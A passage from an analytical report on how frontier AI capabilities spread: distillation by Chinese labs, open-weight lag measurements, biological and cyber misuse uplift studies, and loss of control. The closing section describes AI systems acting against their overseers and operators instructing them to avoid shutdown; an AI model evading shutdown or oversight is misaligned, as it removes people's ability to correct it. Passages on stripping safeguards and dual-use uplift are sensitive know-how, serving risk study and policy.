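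China's government rejects the charge. Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry had already said in July that many American companies distill Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

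### How much does distillation explain?

There is strong evidence that Chinese developers distilled American models on a large scale. Anthropic traced some of the accounts involved to particular researchers, and Chinese scientists describe the practice in their own papers. It is much less clear how much distillation contributed to the quality of the Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The American security expert Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted by Just Security, called it "part of the reason".

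Some details of the government's case are shaky. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, but DeepSeek had published R1 in January. Data from the two models may have gone into later versions of DeepSeek's models, but it could not have been used to train the original R1, which made the company famous. Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to use.

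The volume of text does not settle how much distillation contributed either. The agencies refer to billions of tokens in all, and even 10 billion would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training V3. But those trillions teach a model language and general knowledge, while a comparatively small number of excellent examples near the end of training can teach it to reason or use tools. Anthropic saw the three companies target these skills. Distillation probably accounts for a modest part of what Chinese models know and a larger part of how well they perform on difficult tasks. It cannot replace a strong underlying model, which still requires chips and skilled engineers to build.

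Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting the practice. If those companies do block most distillation traffic, the result would test whether distillation is the main reason Chinese models have kept up. Chinese models would fall well behind if it is, and the gap would stay about the same if it is not.

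American companies can make distillation slower and more expensive. Anthropic looks for groups of linked accounts that send large volumes of repetitive requests targeting one narrow skill, checks the identity of certain customers more strictly, and shares its findings with other companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would mean giving worse answers to any honest customer flagged by mistake. These measures have limited effect because the companies still have to give useful answers to their customers. A developer could stop distillation entirely only by keeping its best model to itself. If a model is published, anyone can distill it without needing an account that the developer could ban.

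Distillation can also increase the risk of misuse, because a developer that distills a model's programming skill does not need to copy its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original safeguards, and if their developers publish the weights, the capabilities become available to everyone without those safeguards.

### Training an equivalent from scratch

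A developer can also reach the same capability through its own work. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, is the most careful study of this route and traces the spread of models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 between 2020 and 2022. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The first successful open replication, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3 and scored about 2% lower on average across 14 tests.

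Building a model like GPT-3 was much cheaper for Meta, which did it later than OpenAI. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B, with better chips accounting for most of the difference. Including experiments and failed attempts, the estimated totals were $49 million and $6 million. Meta's core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25.

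Computing power was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3, followed by a lack of skilled people. EleutherAI, an independent group, tried to replicate the model but failed. Skill and money could partly substitute for each other. Cottier thought that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with a computing budget of about $2 million, but that about four people with suitable experience could have done it with $10 million.

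Imitators gained most from learning how capable GPT-3 was. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build such a model, but had not realized how useful it would be. Technical details mattered less. Cottier estimated that knowing all of OpenAI's training settings saved an imitator about 8% of the computing cost. He thought that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

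Cottier's cases are few and all of one kind, and many of the figures are rough guesses. He gave a 70% chance that the top developers would publish less, and they have since done so. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its design and how the company had trained it. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it showed what the model could do but did not publish the method. DeepSeek released R1 four months later and explained in a paper how it had trained the model.

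Secrecy has therefore delayed competitors less than one might expect. Every competitor learns from a product launch that something is possible, which was also the most valuable piece of information in Cottier's study. Once a developer that is catching up works out the method and publishes it, the leader's secrecy no longer matters. Distillation may have shortened those four months, so R1 is not a clear case of independent work. But competitors took 23 months to catch up when the leader had published its method and four months when it had not, which suggests that the number of well-funded competitors matters more than what the leader publishes. Secrecy probably works better for an advance that a company uses only internally, because outsiders can't learn of it from a product.

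### Ordinary accounts

The easiest way to use a frontier model is through an account on a hosted service, which gives millions of people a new capability on launch day without requiring hardware or technical skill. In Cottier's figures from 2022, generating 150 million words with a downloaded model cost about $240 in computing, but setting it up took up to three months of work by a very good computer science graduate. Generating the same amount of text through OpenAI's service cost $4,000 and took almost no skill.

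Because the provider can refuse, this route does not count as widespread access in the full sense. The distillation campaigns show how unreliable that refusal is. Anthropic did not sell to China, yet resellers opened thousands of accounts with the company and replaced each one it banned. Anthropic eventually caught the campaigns by their volume, repetition and links between accounts. A person who wants help with one attack produces none of these signs, so the provider has to recognize the danger from the content of a few conversations, and a careful user can split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions.

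A provider that notices misuse can still act. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. The company banned the accounts and warned the victims.

### Which routes matter most

The routes below are ordered by how many more people each one allows to use a dangerous capability without anyone being able to deny them access. The order is based on judgment rather than measurement.

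| Route | Rank now | Rank in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | 1 | 2 |
| Independent training | 2 | 1 |
| Distillation | 3 | 4 |
| Ordinary accounts | 4 | 5 |
| Theft | 5 | 3 |

Publishing model weights is currently the most important route because it is the only one that gives the whole world a nearly current model at once and permanently. Independent training and distillation matter mainly because they produce the models that companies then publish. Independent training matters more than distillation because a company that can build strong models could still publish them without distillation, though they would be weaker or arrive later, while a company that can't build strong models has little for distillation to improve. Accounts on developers' services reach the most people and offer the best models, but the developers supervise their use. Theft has so far contributed little,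 as far as is publicly known.

In ten years, independent training should be the most important route. At the rates of cost decline that seem most defensible, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today will come within reach of a $1 million budget in three to six years. After that, it will not matter much whether any large company publishes. Publication will still determine how soon people get newer capabilities, but it depends on perhaps a few dozen companies and their governments, who may stop it. Distilling frontier models depends on the leading developers continuing to sell access to their best ones, and distilling older models will be part of training cheaply. Accounts with providers will matter least for today's capabilities, because anyone a provider turns away will be able to run an old model elsewhere.

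Theft would become a more important route if the others narrowed. If governments stopped publication and the leading developers kept their strongest systems private, stealing the weights would be the only quick way to catch up, and a copy would be worth far more to a rival state than it is now. A policy that succeeded in restricting access would therefore increase the incentive for theft, and would need security near the top of RAND's scale to last. Better AI will help both attackers and defenders, and it is not obvious which will gain more.

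## How far do freely available models trail the best ones?

The strongest open-weight models are two to ten months behind the strongest closed ones, depending on which ability is tested and who tests it. Much of that range comes from differences in how testers measure the gap.

### Counting the months

Researchers measure the lag by giving an open-weight model and a series of closed ones the same tests, finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day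 every day until the next such release, so the average over several months is longer than the figure at launch. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

This method shows the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models can match. It doesn't show when open-weight models will match today's best closed model, which depends on how fast both groups improve.

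### AISI's hacking tests

The most detailed public measurement of this gap is for hacking. In July 2026 AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. Each task tested a skill such as finding flaws in software or working out how a program functions without its source code. Eighteen tasks needed a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 needed one to three years of security experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and 8 needed more than ten.

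GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on its simulated 32-step break-in to a company network of about 20 machines. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even at release. AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two. The equivalent lag for open-weight models from January to September 2025 was 6 to 10 months.

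AISI gives the network result less weight than the results on narrow tasks. It has only a few such networks, and when a run stalls, it can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The network also had no active defenders. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help if a model sometimes succeeds, but not if it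 can never get past a certain step.

Kimi K3 came out that same month. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on the same network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading closed models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running code of the attacker's choice, in 20 cases on average, while K3 achieved it in none. Yet on the general index that Raschka used, K3 was only 95 days behind when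 its weights came out.

Later results for hacking fall in the same range as AISI's July figure. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported on a hacking version of Epoch AI's capability index. The top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

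In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Mythos 5 dates from June and K3.1 Pro's weights from November, a lag of about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made an unusually large jump in hacking ability, and in July AISI did not know whether open-weight models would repeat it. K3.1 Pro appears to have done so about seven months after the closed models.

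### Measures of general ability

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. On this index, it found that freely available models trailed the best ones by an average of about three months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a plausible range of one to five months. The gap closed temporarily in mid-2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, but this increase is too small to show that the gap is growing.

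These averages depend on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is better by more than statistical noise could explain. If the open-weight model must score higher, the average lag rises from four months to six. The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points in early 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Four months is therefore a low estimate of the lag.

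CAISI found longer lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI had earlier placed DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the best models.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
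| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 5 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

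### Why the figures disagree

DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's narrow hacking tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's wider set of tests. The choice of test can evidently change the measured gap by several months.

The measured lag seems to depend heavily on whether developers could have seen the test questions. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open-weight model did. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, or on close imitations of them, and so raise its score by more than its general ability.

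GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. In CAISI's tests, it scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, where three leading American models scored between 91% and 96%. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 42%, while the American models scored 61%, 78% and 80%. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on this test CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. The contrast between the science and programming results is partly because all the models got close to full marks on the science questions, leaving little room for a gap. But GLM-5.2 was also much closer to the American models on a public programming test, where it scored 75% and they scored between 81% and 90%.

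Private benchmarks may exaggerate the lag somewhat. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one private mathematics benchmark, which could have helped closed models reach high scores early. For unfamiliar work, a lag of six to nine months fits most of the evidence.

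Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested. The Decoder suggests distillation as the reason: Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would have obtained few examples of hacking. That may be true of K3, but it can't be a general rule, because CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier in hacking and six months behind in overall ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are tuning their open-weight models for security work, which could make up for what they cannot distill.

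### What a lag in months leaves out

All these counts start on the day a closed model becomes public, which may be long after its developer finished it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI finished GPT-4's training 218 days before releasing it. The leading developers are therefore further ahead of open-weight models than these counts suggest, though companies that publish weights also take some time to prepare a release. If a closed developer delays a release for safety testing, the measured lag gets shorter even though open-weight models are no closer to catching up.

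Test scores may also overstate how well open-weight models handle long or loosely defined work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as drafting short research articles and building data tools. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their selection of tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. The evidence is mixed, though. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months, close to Epoch AI's general figure.

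None of these studies measured the lag in biology, the field that matters most for some of the worst forms of misuse. AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other abilities, and CAISI tested how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions but not whether its answers are correct. There is some indirect evidence in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, where the best models overtook PhD-level experts on AISI's open-ended biology questions at the beginning of 2024. If open-weight models were a year behind, they would have passed the same point in early 2025.

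A model can also be well behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

### Will the gap widen or close?

The main reason to expect a wider gap is that AI now speeds up research inside the leading companies. METR, an independent evaluator that saw Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research.

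Suppose the frontier now moves at twice its old speed, open-weight developers keep to the old speed, and the lag starts at four months. After *t* months (for *t* of four or more), the lag in months is

L = t/2 + 2

which gives eight months after one year and 14 after two. Open-weight developers are unlikely to stand still like this, because they can use AI in their own research too, including the closed models on sale. But if the frontier keeps accelerating, the lag could grow faster than the formula implies.

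The leaders also have more computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where most of the strongest open-weight models come from. This imbalance has not yet produced a long lag, but it may matter more if research comes to depend on running large numbers of AI agents. Leading companies could also keep their best models for internal use, which would make them harder to imitate. Companies that now release their models' weights may become more hesitant to do so. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios, although Epoch AI counted it among the open-weight models by October.

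Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap is shrinking in cycles. In each cycle, a leading company finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then others work out the method and catch up. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first "reasoning" model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the first reliable model for long independent tasks. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each cycle. But GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it, which makes the improvement look much less regular.

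Mozilla found that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. A similar projection has already failed. In June 2026, Dborin (*Prediction*, 2026) extended the trend in the lag on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

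Past measurements differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI's estimates of the gap in hacking ability fell between 2025 and mid-2026, Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose slightly, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had been growing since January 2025. A lag of three months to a year seems the best guess for the next year or two. After that, the size of the lag depends a lot on whether AI-assisted research helps the leading developers more than those behind them.

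### Two years out of ten

Even a much longer lag would make a limited difference over a decade. The table shows how long the public would have had a capability by the end of 2036, depending on when it first appears in a closed model.

| First appears in a closed model | Public access with a 4-month lag | Public access with a 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 9.7 years | 8 years |
| End of 2030 | 5.7 years | 4 years |
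| End of 2034 | 1.7 years | none |

Lengthening the lag from 4 months to 24 would shorten the public's access to a capability that exists today by only about a sixth over the decade. The extra 20 months could still be valuable to people building defenses. But only capabilities that first appear in the last two years would stay out of public hands until the decade ends.

A growing lag would delay public access for longer. If the frontier permanently moved at twice the speed of the open-weight models, as in the calculation above, a capability that appeared *s* months from now would become public 2*s* + 4 months from now. Everything the leading companies achieved in the next 58 months, almost five years, would still be public within ten years. This assumes that someone keeps publishing models. If every company stopped, the date would depend instead on how quickly training costs fell.

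## What catastrophic harm could wide access make possible?

Wide access to an AI capability raises the risk of a catastrophe only if it lets people do harm that they could not have done anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this added danger marginal risk and propose a six-step test for it. The analyst:

1. names the threat and the people who might carry it out
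2. estimates how much of this harm happens without open-weight models
3. describes the defenses that already exist
4. looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm
5. asks how easily defenders could respond
6. states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against these steps and found no evidence of marginal risk in those on biology and hacking. They did not conclude that the risk was zero, and the open-weight models of early 2024 were far weaker than today's.

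The result of the test depends on whether the analyst compares an open-weight model with the internet alone, a closed model, or the open-weight models people already have. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the risk from Beam, the company's first open-weight model, as "Limited" because Beam does not materially expand the threat relative to similar open-weight models. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but it can hide a gradual rise in risk across releases. If each new model made an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the model before it, and developers treated each increase as immaterial, the chance of success would more than double after eight releases.

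### Why biological attacks have been hard

An infectious disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it, so a biological attack is probably the most plausible way for a small group to kill a very large number of people. The groups that have tried one have mostly failed.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had money, laboratories and members with scientific degrees. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread a bacterium and a toxin in and around Tokyo, but caused no known deaths. It had more success with chemical weapons, and its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands.

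Aum's money and textbooks did not make up for its lack of people experienced in this work. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practicing and watching others, and can't easily write it down. A beginner may carry on for weeks with a failed culture that would look wrong to an experienced biologist. A secretive group also has trouble getting help, because any specialist it approaches might go to the police. Aum was also hasty and badly managed, so lack of expertise was not its only problem.

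With an open-weight model, such a group could get expert answers without telling anyone. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that nobody can detect this kind of misuse once capable models run on local hardware. That is true of the conversations with the model, but attackers still have to obtain materials and equipment, which can give them away. They also have to make enough of the agent and deliver it without infecting themselves.

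### What happens when novices get help from AI

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model helps beginners in a real laboratory, using a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience.

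The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading closed models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody gave either group instructions or told them which materials to use.

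Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with it succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For almost every intermediate step, more people reached it with AI than without. But the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

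So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. The result is therefore compatible with no benefit, but a very large benefit looks unlikely for novices using the models of that period. Small gains could still compound over a long project. If AI made each of six steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, independently of the others, the whole project would be about 7.5 times as likely to succeed. The trial provides little evidence of such compounding, since the estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3.

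AI made a much bigger difference to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and more than 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is larger because it is a ratio of odds. On questions about dangerous human pathogens, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it, while experts without AI scored 31%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took.

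The exception was a long virology design problem, on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper for that problem, which may have removed the advantage of using AI to find it. On many of the other tests, the models did better alone than novices did with them.

The two studies are fairly consistent. AI can supply answers that a novice could not find or work out, but laboratory work requires more than answers. Inexperience with AI may explain some of the gap between getting answers and succeeding in the laboratory, since 40% of the AI users in the laboratory trial never gave a model a picture of their work. People will probably get better at using AI, and models have improved since mid-2025.

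### Attack plans on paper

A larger study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), asked 527 people without advanced training to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plot. Some used an AI model that Amazon had not yet released, while others had only an ordinary search engine. Another group planned without AI on one day and revised their plans with it the next. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped write.

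AI materially improved only the radiological plans. By the lowest of the experts' average estimates, the AI-assisted radiological plans had a 21% chance of causing at least 100 casualties, compared with 2.6% for the biological ones. Radioactive material does not multiply as a virus does, so AI helped most clearly with attacks that have a lower possible death toll than biological ones.

A gain counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans, so smaller gains in biology may not have counted. Amazon later gave the model more safety training and improved its filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that it then stayed below the thresholds. Users of an open-weight model could remove both protections.

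In a trial of open-weight models, Reflection AI gave 20 people with no science background five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored 17 of the 20 plans at zero, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model offers novices material help. The one high score also matters more than the median of zero, because a catastrophe does not require the typical user to succeed. But nobody tested whether that plan would have worked, and the score may reflect an unusually able participant.

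### Whose chances does AI improve?

Most of these studies recruited novices, who may not pose the greatest risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Suppose 1,000 untrained people each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out a deadly biological attack, and 20 trained people each have a 1 in 100 chance. If AI makes all of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of attacks rises by 0.004 among the untrained people and by 0.08 among the trained ones, which is 20 times as much. But if AI raised each untrained person's chance to 1 in 100, the expected number of attacks by untrained people would be 10. Nothing in the laboratory trial suggests that AI comes close to doing this. Repeating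 such trials as models improve is still worth the expense, because this is the change that would make wide access catastrophic. Reflection AI is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Open-weight models already have much of the necessary knowledge. Reflection AI tested 13 of them on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. They scored between 48% and 61%, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. The company also sent them 398 high-risk biological requests that a model should refuse. Beam refused about 65% and one other model refused 77%, but ten of the 13 refused fewer than 36%.

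People who want dangerous answers often don't need to remove a model's safeguards, and when they do, someone else may already have removed them. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, that people had altered specifically to remove safeguards.

In mid-2025, open-weight models may have added fairly little risk in biology beyond that of closed models. About 90% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, even though they mostly used closed models. The added risk grows as developers of closed models improve their filters, because nobody can force the same improvement on copies of open-weight models that people already have.

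### Hacking by many small attackers

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open-weight model. The browser and network tests in the previous section show that open-weight models can now do this and more. They are still weaker than the best closed models, and no one has yet shown that they can succeed against active defenders.

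The best-documented real campaign, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, used a closed model. Anthropic could describe the campaign because it could see how the group used Claude. The publisher of an open-weight model can't see how people use it, so a shortage of documented attacks with these models is weak evidence that few have happened.

Closed access probably protects less against hacking than against biological attacks. Security staff search for flaws every day, and Kapoor and colleagues note that a provider has trouble telling them apart from criminals. A provider can more easily refuse requests for detailed help with a pandemic virus, because few honest customers need it.

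For now, hardware also limits who can misuse the largest open-weight models, though this limit will weaken as costs fall. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the danger from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and modifying these models takes substantial computing power and skill.

Small attacks could add up to a catastrophe if enough of them happen at once. Suppose attackers shut down 50 hospitals for a week each. Neighboring hospitals can take the patients if the attacks are spread over a year and a whole country. But if all 50 close in the same week in one region, there may be nowhere to send the patients, and many more people would die. The attackers wouldn't have to coordinate. If all the hospitals used software with the same flaw, and a cheap model could exploit it, many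 criminals could have the same opportunity in the same week.

There are also good reasons to expect the attacks not to combine in this way. Most criminal hackers want money, which they couldn't collect through a collapsed banking system. When one attack reveals a flaw, the software's maker can fix it for everyone who installs the update. And having more attackers doesn't raise the risk if no model available to them can get into the systems that matter. But if 10,000 groups each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is nearly 10%.

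Kapoor and colleagues' fairly hopeful view of hacking depends on defenders continuing to have better access to the best tools and paying to use them. Better access is plausible while open-weight models trail closed ones. But it is doubtful that a small hospital or water company will pay for the tools, since it may lack both the money and the staff.

### What terrorists do with AI so far

Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has already integrated AI into combat and day-to-day operations, according to Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among terrorists' main uses of AI, and that the overall effect will probably be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

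A more skeptical article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, argues that many of the anticipated threats from terrorists' use of AI remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools that are easy to adapt. That preference is a good reason to doubt that most groups will attempt a biological weapon, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will use AI, because a free model that answers questions well is the sort of tool they prefer.

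Past experience also gives little reason to trust confident forecasts. According to another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, senior US officials before the attacks of September 11, 2001, were so worried about states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda, despite a stream of CIA warnings.

Two recent studies deal directly with malicious groups outside governments. The Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Juelich and two co-authors, in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that something has already gone wrong and work back to the likely causes. The paper examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major attack. It includes two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such cyber, biological or chemical attack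 may occur.

Committing to predictions in advance is useful, because after an attack almost anyone can explain why it was bound to happen that way. But predictions about how the first attack will occur can be checked only after it happens. Ten years without an attack would not prove them wrong, so they are little help in estimating how likely an attack is.

The other study comes from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project to map how malicious actors could get access to AI and then to look for policy responses. In November 2026 the institute published Lopez Conte's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, a study of the growing risks as open models spread to malicious groups and of why policy has not kept pace with the technology.

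Better measurement would help settle these disagreements. US government testing of new models covers hacking and biological and chemical weapons, but the Combating Terrorism Center found no apparent plans to systematically measure how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism in general.

### Loss of control with thousands of operators

A catastrophe could happen without anyone intending harm, through loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. A leading developer can test its systems before using them, monitor them and shut them down. Once thousands of groups run or train equally capable systems, some will skip these precautions, and a few may deliberately tell a system to act on its own and avoid shutdown. The danger then depends on the least careful group, as it does with decisions to publish.

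Experts disagree about whether loss of control belongs in an assessment of open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues set aside what they call "speculative AI takeover scenarios". Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases the risk more than selling access to a closed model does. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.ai, which publishes some of the strongest open-weight models and so has an interest in the answer.

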